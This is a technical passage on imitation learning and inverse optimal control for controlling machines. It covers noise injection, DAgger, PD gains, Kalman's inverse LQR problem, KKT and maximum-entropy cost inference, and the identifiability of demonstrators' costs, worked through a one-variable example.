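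Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. They compared it with two interactive methods: DAgger, in which the demonstrator corrects the learner's runs, and DART, which shapes the injected noise to resemble the learner's errors.

| | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 300 | 300 |
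| Noise levels σ | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Share of clean runs | 50% | 50% |
| Rounds for DAgger and DART | 5 | 5 |
| Outcome | Sufficiently large noise matched both interactive methods | Noise injection worked reliably; both interactive methods could fall short |

Each method had the same number of recorded runs, and each result came from five separately trained networks with 100 test runs. On HalfCheetah, larger noise gave better policies within the tested range. At σ = 1, the noise changed each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the executed actions at that noise level failed badly, while training on the intended ones improved on plain cloning. The Humanoid comparison has no error bars, so the size of the advantage there is hard to judge.

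Adding noise also makes the demonstrations more dangerous. A Humanoid run ends when the figure falls, and Zhang and colleagues set the highest noise level so that the recordings kept about 80% of their possible steps. The falls that cut off the rest did no damage in simulation but would wreck a real robot.

In the one-number system, the actuator can push no harder than 0.7. If noise can reduce that push by 0.1, the demonstrator can be sure of holding the system only between −3 and 3, instead of between −3.5 and 3.5. An engineer who wants to record safely must stay inside the smaller interval, so the data will lack examples from the edge of the safe set, where recovery matters most. The method also needs to record the action the demonstrator intended separately from the action the system executes. Software can do this with a joystick by adding noise after recording the signal, but not when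 a person moves a slack arm by hand.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Noise produces deviations at random, whereas DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects data wherever the learner actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let that policy control the machine, perhaps taking turns with the demonstrator, and record the states it reaches.
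3. Ask the demonstrator which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that works best in use.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. Write ℓₙ(π) for the average error of policy π on the states that the n-th policy visited. The *regret* after N rounds is

(1/N) Σ ℓₙ(πₙ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓₙ(π)

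which compares the policies that the loop actually used with the best single policy in hindsight. If the regret shrinks towards zero, the average of ℓₙ(πₙ) approaches the error of that best policy, and at least one policy in the sequence must be no worse than the average. Its error is small on its own states, which behaviour cloning cannot promise. For suitably convex losses, retraining on all the data makes the regret vanish. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the argument explains why the loop should help but doesn't guarantee it.

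Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, and that one wrong action raises the remaining cost by at most c if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The excess cost of a run is then at most cHε. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and c = 5, this bound is 0.5, compared with about 5 under Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning. But if one mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, even the demonstrator can't show the policy how to recover. In that case c is as large as H, and the bound again grows quadratically with H.

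The loop's main hazard is that an unfinished policy controls the machine. In the one-number example, a policy trained only at x = 0 may do nothing, in which case a bump of 0.1 again grows until x leaves the safe set. The demonstrator's answers from the first nine steps would be enough to find the gain of 0.7, and x has reached only 0.52 by then, so it would be better to stop the run there.

In *human-gated* variants, a person watches the controller and takes over when it seems to be heading into danger, and the learner trains on the person's actions while in control. This limits the danger only if the person reacts in time. If a takeover takes one second and the controller acts ten times a second, the deviation grows 6.2-fold during that second, so the person must decide to take over before x reaches 0.57.

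In *robot-gated* variants, the learner signals for human help, for instance when several separately trained networks disagree about the next action. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, but networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake without disagreeing. If they all learned to do nothing at x = 0, they might all do nothing at x = 2.

Taking over also improves the labels. In the original loop, a human demonstrator labels recorded states without feeling the car respond, and may well overcorrect. The one-number system tolerates this, since the person could exaggerate every correction threefold before the learned feedback became unstable. For a machine with a narrower margin, engineers might prefer an algorithmic demonstrator or labels from actual takeovers.

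### A plasma example

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) applies DAgger to a simulated plasma, the hot gas of charged particles inside a fusion reactor. Small disturbances in the plasma can grow exponentially. The demonstrator is a formula that cancels the plasma's own electric field, but it needs the position and velocity distribution of all the particles, which no real sensor measures. The learner instead gets a short history of readings from four density sensors.

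Xia and colleagues prove that cloning can fail here even with a tiny error. They construct a policy whose error ε lies in a wave pattern that the demonstrator's runs never contain. The resulting electric field grows roughly as ε e^(0.257t), so making the error a thousand times smaller delays the growth by only about 27 time units. If the error is small on the learner's own runs, then with high probability the field stays below a decaying term plus a multiple of √ε (1 + t)⁹ for a time proportional to ε^(−2/9). This bound also grows quickly, but making the error a thousand times smaller multiplies the guaranteed time by 4.6 instead of adding a fixed amount. The theorem does not show that DAgger will reach such a small error.

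In the experiment, each learner had 1,200 runs to train on, and Xia and colleagues tested them from 60 new starting conditions:

| Controller | Median electric energy at time 60 | Mean time until energy reaches 1 (runs end at 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0000004 | 80.0 |
| Cloning | 0.750 | 61.3 |
| Cloning with noise in 800 runs | 0.624 | 61.4 |
| DAgger, 800 runs corrected | 0.034 | 74.8 |

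A second round of corrections brought no clear improvement over the first. The corrected policy still had tens of thousands of times the demonstrator's energy.

Noise injection did much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Xia and colleagues used noise of only 0.2% of the normal variation in the demonstrator's actions. Another is that the plasma can amplify small control errors even when the demonstrator is in control, so it is doubtful that the second theorem's stability condition holds. The learner also saw only part of the state. The comparison therefore does not show that corrections beat well-chosen noise in general.

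The loop is much easier to run in simulation. During data collection, the researchers used the learner's action 60% of the time and the demonstrator's otherwise. They cut off recordings that were clearly diverging, which they could not do to a real plasma. On a real reactor, the demonstrator also could not label the states, because its formula needs information that the sensors do not provide.

### The controller underneath the policy

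When a policy outputs target positions, its errors reach the machine through another controller, usually a *proportional-derivative* (PD) one. For a joint at position q with target a, this applies the force

K_p (a − q) − K_d q̇

plus a term to cancel gravity. The *stiffness* K_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the *damping* K_d resists its speed q̇. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses how these two gains change the effect of an error ξ in the target. If e is the resulting deviation from the demonstrator's path and m the mass, then near that path

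m ë = −K_p e − K_d ė + K_p ξ

A stiffer spring pulls the joint back harder, but it also passes on the policy's error more strongly. If the errors are independent from moment to moment with intensity σ², the variance of the deviation settles at σ² K_p / (2K_d). Halving the stiffness or doubling the damping halves this variance, because a soft, heavily damped joint averages out a rapidly changing target.

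Seo combines this with the policy's prediction error to bound the probability that the deviation ever exceeds a set limit. The bound depends on the prediction error multiplied by an amplification factor, which the gains determine. A policy with a smaller error on held-out recordings can therefore be more dangerous than one with a larger error, if the gains amplify its error more.

He checked this in two simulations. In the first, he fed random errors into a single joint for one second and counted a run as failed if the joint strayed more than 0.3 from its path. In the second, cloned neural networks moved a robot arm to pick up and place a can. He trained three networks for each setting and counted a run as failed if the joints strayed too far from the demonstrator's path.

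| Gains | Single joint: failed runs | Robot arm: error on held-out data | Robot arm: failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The networks with the lowest error on held-out data failed most often. This agrees with *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026), which found that behaviour cloning works best with soft, heavily damped gains.

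Soft gains can also make a robot less safe. In the single-joint simulation, a deviation takes about 0.8 seconds to shrink by two thirds with the soft, heavily damped setting, and about 0.2 seconds with the stiff, lightly damped one. The softer robot is therefore slower to follow a command to move out of the way. A steady outside force F displaces the joint by F/K_p, so halving the stiffness K_p doubles the displacement. This helps when a person pushes the arm aside, but it also makes the arm sag more under a heavy load.

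The gains also cannot correct a constant policy error. If ξ is constant, the joint settles where K_p e = K_p ξ, so e = ξ whatever the stiffness. A policy that always aims 2 cm too far left will end up 2 cm too far left with any gains. Seo's analysis assumes independent errors with zero mean. This assumption fits sensor noise better than it fits the errors of a policy that has drifted into states the recordings did not cover.

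## Recovering the cost behind observed behaviour

In inverse optimal control, an engineer infers the demonstrator's cost function and then computes a controller from it. The alternative is often to choose the cost function's weights by trial and error. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes a number of designers who tried one set of weights after another until the controller behaved well, so the real criterion was their own judgement. If a skilled operator already behaves well, an engineer might be able to infer suitable weights from recordings of that operator.

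### Kalman's question

In 1964 Kalman asked which costs, if any, make a given control law optimal. The problem has to be restricted, because with a free choice of cost even an unstable controller can count as optimal. He assumed a linear system with a single control variable, a linear feedback law acting on a fully measured state, and a quadratic cost, none of which change over time.

Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the size of its *return difference* is at least 1 at every frequency. If the feedback loop is cut at the actuator and a sine wave of size 1 is fed in, the wave passes through the machine and the controller and comes back changed. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by the size of this difference, so it reduces the effect at frequencies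 where the size is above 1 and amplifies it where the size is below 1.

Take a machine that moves continuously according to dx/dt = ax + u, with a positive, and the feedback u = −kx. At frequency ω the squared size of the return difference is

(ω² + (k − a)²) / (ω² + a²)

Any k above a stabilises the machine, but this ratio is at least 1 only when k is at least 2a. The matching cost is the integral of qx² + u² over time, with state weight q = k(k − 2a). If k is between a and 2a, q is negative, so larger deviations would reduce the state term of the cost.

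### Inferring the aims of human operators

Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's theory to people in a report for NASA. In the experiments they used, a person watched an error on a display and moved a control to cancel it. Other researchers had already fitted a linear model to each person's responses. Obermayer and Muckler dropped the reaction delay from the model, because the theory does not allow for one, and computed the cost for which the remaining control law would be optimal.

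In the simplest case, the model has a gain and a lag. If 1/a is the lag time and K is the gain divided by the lag time, the state weight is q = K(K + 2a), which is close to K² when K is much larger than a. Earlier experiments had found that people keep K roughly constant as the signal they track varies, as they would if they minimised the same cost throughout.

The more complicated tasks gave less encouraging results. Many of the weights were negative, and in one set of eight models the weight on the third state variable was negative every time. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that the operators might have minimised something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute error, or might have responded to a variable that the fitted model left out, such as a rate of change. For one model, the researchers added a moderate response to the missing variable and obtained positive weights.

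Most conditions also had only one operator, and the instructions to keep the error small were vague, so each operator could have chosen a different balance between error and effort. The negative weights are therefore weak evidence of whether the operators were behaving sensibly.

### The inverse problem for the one-number system

A digital controller acts in steps, which changes the formulas slightly. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the feedback law that minimises a quadratic cost for linear dynamics. Take the one-number system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with the cost Σ (q x² + u²), so that the control weight is 1. Write Px² for the lowest possible cost from state x onwards. The general LQR equations, which Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, set out in matrix form, reduce to

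k = 1.2P / (1 + P)

P = q + 1.44P / (1 + P)

A designer starts with q, solves the second equation for P and gets the gain k from the first. The inverse problem starts with the observed gain. The demonstrator's k of 0.7 gives P = 0.7/(1.2 − 0.7) = 1.4, and then q = 1.4 − 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.56. So the demonstrator acts as if a squared deviation mattered a little over half as much as a squared push of the same size. For any other gain the same steps give

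q = k/(1.2 − k) − 1.2k

| Gain k | State weight q | Deviation multiplied each step by | Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.9 | 67% to 733% |
| 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 55% to 600% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 33% to 367% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 29% to 314% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.4 | 25% to 275% |
| 1.1 | 9.68 | 0.1 | 18% to 200% |
| 1.3 | −14.56 | −0.1 | 15% to 169% |

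All these gains lie between 0.2 and 2.2, so they stabilise the system. But only gains from about 0.37 to just under 1.2 are optimal for a cost with a non-negative q. For any other gain, whatever the weights, some gain in that range has a lower cost. Starting from x = 1, gains of 1.1 and 1.3 both give squared deviations that add up to 1.01, but the squared pushes add up to 1.22 with the first and 1.71 with the second. With a gain of 0.3, the deviation shrinks so slowly that the squared pushes add up to 0.47, compared with 0.44 for a gain of 0.37, and the squared deviations also have a larger sum.

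At the lower end of the range, q is zero, so the cost includes only effort. Doing nothing would then have the lowest cost, so 0.37 is the best gain only among those that stabilise the system. A gain of exactly 1.2 removes the deviation in one step and would be optimal only if the cost did not include effort.

Knowing the cost lets an engineer calculate a new gain when the machine changes. Suppose a heavier load raises the factor 1.2 to 1.8. The copied gain of 0.7 leaves a factor of 1.1, so deviations grow by 10% a step. Solving the LQR equations again with q = 0.56 gives a gain of 1.35, which shrinks the deviation to 45% of its previous size at each step. This requires the engineer to know the new factor, and the demonstrator's priorities must still be appropriate under the new load.

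The inferred cost is also less certain than the gain. If noise in the recordings leaves the gain anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, q could be between 0.28 and 1.04, a nearly fourfold range. With more than one state variable, different costs can produce exactly the same gain.

### What optimality brings

Optimality for a quadratic cost also says something about how the controller copes with a machine that differs from its model. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, derive the classical *stability margins* from the return difference. If its size never falls below α, where α is at most 1, the loop stays stable when the actuator's strength changes by any constant factor between

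1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α)

The loop also stays stable when the signal's phase shifts by less than arccos(1 − α²/2). A phase shift is a delay measured as a fraction of a cycle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. Kalman's condition gives α = 1 for a continuous-time LQR. The actuator's strength can then fall by up to half or rise by any amount, and the loop tolerates 60 degrees of extra phase. These limits apply when either strength or phase changes, but not when both change together.

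Lehtomaki and colleagues report that military specifications for piloted aircraft required such margins to allow for modelling errors, wear, changing conditions and maintenance mistakes. A learned controller faces all of these, so it would benefit from inheriting an optimal demonstrator's margins.

The figures depend on conditions that are easy to miss. Real machines respond more weakly as signals get faster, and Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that this always pushes α below 1. With several actuators, the margins also depend on how the cost function weighs each actuator's effort against the others', and an unfavourable choice of weights can make the margins vanishingly small.

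Acting in steps also reduces the margins somewhat. In the one-number system with k = 0.7, the return difference falls to 0.68 for a signal that changes sign at every step, although the gain is optimal. The phase margin is 56 degrees, and the loop stays stable if every action arrives one step late, but not two. The last column of the table shows that the upper gain limit is finite, and that at k = 0.37 the actuator can lose only 45% of its strength before the loop becomes unstable.

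An actuator at its limit behaves like a weakened one. At x = 3.5, the push commanded by the demonstrator's law is 2.45, but the actuator delivers 0.7, or 29% of that. This fraction is exactly the lower limit in the table for k = 0.7, and x = 3.5 is the edge of the safe set.

The classical margins also hold only if the controller measures the whole state. With incomplete or noisy sensors, engineers usually add a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Lehtomaki and colleagues warn that adding the filter reduces robustness, although procedures exist for recovering it.

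In the one-number system, suppose the filter corrects its estimate by 0.4 times the gap between measurement and prediction, which is the best value when the sensor noise has about 50 times the variance of the disturbances. With the gain still at 0.7, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator falls below 64% of its strength, whereas with direct measurement it tolerates a drop to 29%. This happens because the filter predicts as if the actuator were at full strength and corrects the resulting errors too slowly. We therefore can't assume that a learner driving from a camera has the margins of a demonstrator that measured everything, even if both minimise the same cost.

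### Fitting only optimal gains

Palan and colleagues use Kalman's idea to improve the copying of actions. They consider a linear machine x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) plus random disturbances, with known matrices A and B, and a policy u = Kx. Plain fitting is behaviour cloning with a linear policy, and with few recordings the resulting K may not stabilise the machine at all. They therefore add what they call a *Kalman constraint*, which allows K only if it is optimal for some quadratic cost with state weights Q and control weights R. In equations, there must be matrices P, Q and R with

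Q + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0

RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0

where P and Q are positive semidefinite (the matrix version of non-negative) and R is positive definite. For a given K, checking this is a convex problem, so a standard solver can settle it. When K is unknown too, the equations multiply unknowns together and the problem is no longer convex. Palan and colleagues alternate between improving K with the cost held fixed and improving the cost with K held fixed. They start from six different points and keep the best result, with no guarantee that it is the best possible.

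They ran three sets of simulations:

- a random system with four state variables and two controls
- the same system with a tenth of the recorded control values flipped in sign
- a Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet

All the demonstrations contained heavy noise. Plain fitting sometimes returned a policy with infinite long-run cost, meaning that it failed to stabilise the system. The constrained fit never did, and it found low-cost policies from few demonstrations. The average costs that Palan and colleagues report for plain fitting leave out the infinite cases, so they understate the difference between the two methods. Each comparison used ten random repetitions, which is too few to rule out occasional failures.

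In the one-number system, the constraint would lower a noisy gain estimate of 1.5 to just under 1.2. This is an improvement if the demonstrator's true gain is 0.7, but if the demonstrator really uses 1.5, which is stable but wasteful, the constraint prevents an accurate copy.

The equations also allow a potentially unsafe solution, with K, P and Q all zero, because doing nothing is optimal for a cost that ignores the state. On the one-number system, the constraint therefore allows a gain of 0 as well as gains from 0.37 upwards. A noisy estimate of 0.15 is closer to 0 than to 0.37, so an exact solver would return the policy that does nothing, which leaves the system unstable. This did not happen in Palan and colleagues' tests. Requiring Q to be strictly positive definite rules out the zero solution.

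### Nonlinear machines

For most nonlinear machines no formula links the cost to the best policy. Researchers usually assume that the cost is a weighted sum

c(x, u) = θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + …

where the engineer chooses the terms φ, such as squared joint speed or squared torque, and the learner estimates the weights θ. If the list leaves out something that the demonstrator cares about, no choice of weights will put it back.

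*Nested optimisation* tries out weights and compares the results with the recordings. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, write its objective essentially as

minimise over θ: Σ ‖ŷᵢ(θ) − yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the i-th recorded motion and ŷᵢ(θ) is the optimal motion for the weights θ in the same situation. An outer search proposes weights, and an inner one solves a complete optimal control problem for each proposal. This makes the method slow.

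When the inner problem yields a feedback policy, the engineer can simulate that policy from the recorded starting state and compare the result with the recording. This comparison, a *closed-loop loss*, can reveal differences that a comparison of single actions misses. On the one-number system, gains of 0.2 and 1.2 are equally far from the demonstrator's 0.7, so comparing single actions gives them the same score on any set of recorded states. In a simulated run, the deviation never shrinks with a gain of 0.2 and disappears in one step with a gain of 1.2. The reliability of a closed-loop loss depends on the accuracy of the model used in the simulation.

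A faster approach avoids the inner search by *minimising the violation of optimality conditions*. At the lowest point of a smooth function the slope is zero. For a problem with equality constraints h(z) = 0, such as the dynamics, the corresponding Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions say that the slope of the cost must balance a weighted sum of the slopes of the constraints. The learner inserts the recorded motions into these conditions and looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying them:

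minimise over θ and νᵢ: Σ ‖∇c(yᵢ; θ) + ∇h(yᵢ)ᵀνᵢ‖²

Here c(yᵢ; θ) is the cost of the whole recorded motion and νᵢ contains the weights on the constraints. Because θ and νᵢ enter linearly, this is ordinary least squares once the learner has fixed the scale of θ. For the one-number system with control weight 1, the condition reduces to

q x(t) + u(t−1) − 1.2u(t) = 0

Under the demonstrator's policy, u(t−1) is −1.4x(t) and u(t) is −0.7x(t), so q must be 0.56, as before.

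*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, does not require the demonstrator to be perfect. It assumes that a demonstrator produces a run τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z(θ)

where c(τ) is the total cost of the run and Z(θ) adds up exp(−c) over all possible runs. Costly runs are possible but rare. The learner chooses θ to maximise Σ log p(τᵢ), the log-probability of the recordings. For the one-number system with q = 0.56, this model predicts actions that scatter around −0.7x with a standard deviation of 0.46. Multiplying both weights in the cost by 100 leaves the average action unchanged but makes the scatter ten times smaller. The recordings therefore also determine the scale of the cost, which reflects how consistent the demonstrator is.

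In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) object that real behaviour doesn't always follow this distribution. A driver who always brakes late, for example, makes the same high-cost mistake every time, and the model would have to treat it as a preference. They also object that the method again requires solving the control problem for each set of weights.

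### Estimates from noisy recordings

Violation methods became popular because they are quick, and with clean data and the right cost terms they recover the weights exactly. When the measurements are noisy, however, the estimates are *inconsistent*, meaning that they do not approach the true weights no matter how many recordings the learner has.

Suppose the recorded actions of the one-number system are exact, but the recorded states have random errors that are on average as large as the states themselves. Least squares divides by the average of x², and the noise doubles that average, so the estimate of q settles at 0.28 instead of 0.56. An error of about 0.06 is enough to cause this in a run of 100 steps from x = 1, because the system spends most of the run very close to zero.

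The optimal gain for q = 0.28 is 0.6, which still stabilises the system comfortably. Behaviour cloning by least squares on the same noisy states would give a gain of 0.35, so an inconsistent cost estimate can still produce a better controller than direct copying. But this example is a mild case because it has a single weight. Bečanović and colleagues cite tests on a two-joint robot arm in which noise of 0.1 degrees led to large errors in both the weights and the motion. They add that researchers using violation methods have rarely recomputed the motion from the weights to check whether it fits the data.

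Their own remedy, a *single-level reformulation*, keeps the objective of nested optimisation but removes the inner search. The learner estimates the weights and a clean version zᵢ of each motion together:

minimise over θ, zᵢ and νᵢ: Σ ‖zᵢ − yᵢ‖², subject to the KKT conditions holding exactly for each zᵢ

The noisy recording is now used only as a reference that the clean motion must stay near. A violation method instead puts the recording directly into the optimality conditions, where the noise distorts the recovered cost.

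Bečanović and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm reaching for a point, with five candidate cost terms and noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees on each joint. The median error in the recovered motion was 2.4 degrees. At some noise levels the recovered weights were wrong even though the motion matched, which they attribute to cost terms that are hard to tell apart. Computing time averaged 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for nested optimisation. The nested version used a gradient-free search, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

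The method does not handle inequality constraints, such as limits on torque or a wall the arm must not touch. The researchers argue that people rarely move near their limits, which is plausible for everyday reaching but less so for an emergency manoeuvre, where the demonstrator may brake or steer as hard as the vehicle allows. The KKT conditions can also hold at a motion that does not minimise the cost function, though this did not happen in their simulations.

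Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, use a stronger optimality condition that covers every allowed state and action. Let V(x) be the lowest expected future cost from x. The extra cost of choosing action u now and acting optimally afterwards is

ψ(x, u) = c(x, u) + αE[V(next state)] − V(x)

where the discount factor α, which is below 1, makes later costs count for less. This extra cost is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal action. The learner therefore looks for weights θ and a function V that minimise the average of ψ over the recorded pairs, while keeping ψ non-negative everywhere. A further condition rules out the useless answer that every action is equally good.

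The unknowns enter ψ linearly, so the problem is convex and has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. To make it finite, the method approximates the functions by polynomials and enforces ψ ≥ 0 by building ψ from sums of squared polynomials. On the one-number system without discounting, the true cost gives

ψ = 0.56x² + u² + 1.4(1.2x + u)² − 1.4x² = 2.4(u + 0.7x)²

which is a single square, and it is zero exactly when the action follows the demonstrator's policy.

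Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials grow, the demonstrator's behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal for the estimated cost. The estimated weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights explain the behaviour. The method allows limits on the actions, because ψ has to be non-negative only for permitted actions. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the resulting controllers handled unfamiliar states and model errors better than behaviour cloning did.

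The proof allows for disturbances to the machine's motion, but it assumes known dynamics, exact measurements and starting states spread over the whole state space. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients for a pendulum with two state variables and one action, and 296,010 for a seven-joint arm with a position, a speed and a torque for each joint.

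In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues extend the method to noisy measurements. The objective uses the data only through averages of products of states and actions, such as x², xu and u². If the engineer knows the distribution of the sensor noise from calibration, the learner can calculate its effect on these averages and remove it. In the one-number example, subtracting the noise variance from the average of the squared measured state restores q = 0.56. The method also uses the known dynamics to improve the averages. It remains convex, and its estimates are consistent, apart from an error that depends on how well the polynomials fit.

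However, the correction requires an accurate calibration. If the calibration understates the noise variance in the example by a fifth, the estimate of q settles at 0.47. The correction also assumes that the noise is independent of the state, which would be false for a camera that becomes less accurate as the object moves away.

Discounting creates a separate safety problem, because a policy can be optimal for a discounted cost without being stable. On the one-number system with α = 0.6 and q = 0.01, the optimal gain is about 0.04, below the 0.2 needed for stability. Discounting gives future damage so little weight that preventing it isn't worth the effort. An engineer who computes a controller from a discounted cost therefore has to check its stability separately, even if the cost estimate is perfect.

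## When the inferred cost is ambiguous or wrong

An inferred cost can be wrong for two reasons. Several costs may explain the recordings equally well, and the learner may return the wrong one. The learner may also rely on a false assumption about how the demonstrator's cost relates to their behaviour, for instance that a person always acts optimally. Well-chosen extra recordings can reduce the ambiguity, but they don't correct a false assumption and may only make the learner more confident in the wrong cost.

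### Costs that produce the same behaviour

Suppose that the cost depends only on the action u, and that a demonstrator always chooses u = 0. Wang and colleagues point out that this action minimises both u² and u⁴. We therefore cannot tell from recordings of this demonstrator which of the two costs is correct, but the difference matters when a new task requires a nonzero action. An action of 0.1 has a cost of 0.01 under u² and 0.0001 under u⁴, while an action of 2 has costs of 4 and 16, respectively.

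Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. This ambiguity is usually harmless, and engineers remove it by fixing one weight, such as setting the control weight to 1 as in the previous section.

*Potential shaping* is harder to notice. It adds to the cost of each step

αΦ(x(t+1)) − Φ(x(t))

where α is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. Over a run, what one step adds the next step takes away, and only the term for the starting state remains, which no policy can change. Without discounting there is also a term for the final state, but this is zero for every policy that brings the system to rest at zero, provided that Φ(0) = 0.

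In the one-number system, the demonstrator's cost is 0.56x² + u². Without discounting, shaping it with Φ = 1.4x² gives 2.4(u + 0.7x)², which the previous section derived as the extra cost of a suboptimal action. We call this the *copying cost* because it penalises only departures from the demonstrator's rule, u = −0.7x. On this machine, it leads to the same policy as the original cost. The recordings don't rule out the copying cost, although a learner restricted by the engineer to the terms x² and u² can't return it because it contains the product xu.

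### When the answer is unique

A task without a fixed end has a constant optimal gain, which may contain too few numbers to determine the cost. With six state variables and one actuator, the gain has 6 entries, but the symmetric matrix of state weights has 21 independent entries. If the task ends at a fixed time, the optimal gain changes as the end approaches, and these changes give more information about the cost.

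Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study this finite-horizon case. The machine follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the demonstrator minimises

x(T)ᵀF x(T) + ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where F weights the final state at time T. The learner knows A and B, and also the demonstrator's gain K(t) at every moment, without noise.

| Weights already known | Weights to recover | When the answer is unique |
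|---|---|---|
| Q and F | R | Exactly when the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the run |
| R and F | Q | If the system is controllable |
| R and Q | F | If the system is controllable |
| R | Q and F | If the system is controllable and a matrix computed from A and B has full column rank |
| None | Q, F and R | Never, because of scaling |

A system is *controllable* if its actuators can bring the state to any value. If they can't influence some part of the state, such as the wind, a cost function can put extra weight on that part without changing the behaviour. Each row of the gain matrix K(t) describes how one actuator responds to the state. If the rows are linearly dependent, some combination of the commands is always zero, so the recording contains no evidence of how the cost function penalises that combination.

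Zhang and Ringh (2024) prove in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear–quadratic systems* that the inferred cost is unique when the control weights R are fixed and the state weights are the same at the end as during the run. The system must be controllable, with an invertible state matrix A and no redundant actuators. The starting states must span the state space, and the longest demonstrations must have more time points than the state has variables. Demonstrations can differ in length, assuming that a person with less time still minimises the same running cost.

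In the one-number system with a final weight of 0.56, the last three gains are 0.68, 0.62 and 0.43. If the learner didn't know the final weight, it could calculate it from the last gain, as 0.43/(1.2 − 0.43) = 0.56, and then calculate q from the gain before it.

If the dynamics are also unknown, many combinations of dynamics and cost fit the same demonstration. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) therefore accept any combination that reproduces the demonstrator's trajectory. That is enough for imitation on the same machine, but it gives an engineer little reason to trust the inferred cost on a different machine.

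Recordings from a second machine can rule out shaped costs. Under the heavier load of the previous section, a demonstrator with the original cost changes to u = −1.35x, whereas the copying cost still predicts −0.7x. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible dynamics determines the cost up to scale and an added constant. But this works only if the demonstrator is optimal on all of those machines.

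### Models of the demonstrator

A learner that assumes exact optimality treats every recorded action as the best one available. If a driver always goes straight, the learner can infer that going straight has a lower cost than turning, but not whether turning left has a higher cost than turning right.

*Noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(u | x) ∝ exp(−β C(x, u))

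Here C(x, u) is the total cost of taking action u now and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means a more consistent demonstrator. The maximum-entropy model from the previous section is similar, except that its demonstrator also allows for their own future randomness.

Under this model, how often a demonstrator makes each mistake shows how much more that mistake costs. Suppose a driver goes straight 90% of the time, left 9% and right 1%. With β = 1, going left must cost ln 10 = 2.3 more than going straight, and going right ln 9 = 2.2 more than going left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that knowing such behaviour perfectly is enough to determine how the true cost ranks all policies on that machine. If the demonstrator is instead assumed to be exactly optimal, two costs can have the same best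 policy and still rank the others differently.

But the model treats systematic errors as preferences, as with the driver who always brakes late. One well-studied example is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides a cost t seconds ahead by something like 1 + t. Suppose that braking for a bend has a cost of 1 in lost time, and that not braking leads, four seconds later, to a harm with a cost of 3. Ten seconds before the braking point, the driver compares 1/11 with 3/15 and plans to brake. At the braking point, the driver compares 1 with 3/5 and doesn't brake. A learner that assumes no discounting would infer that this driver gives the harm a cost of less than 1.

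Researchers have built models of particular biases, including hyperbolic discounting and sensitivity to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024) review this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data as well, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

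### Separating goals from biases

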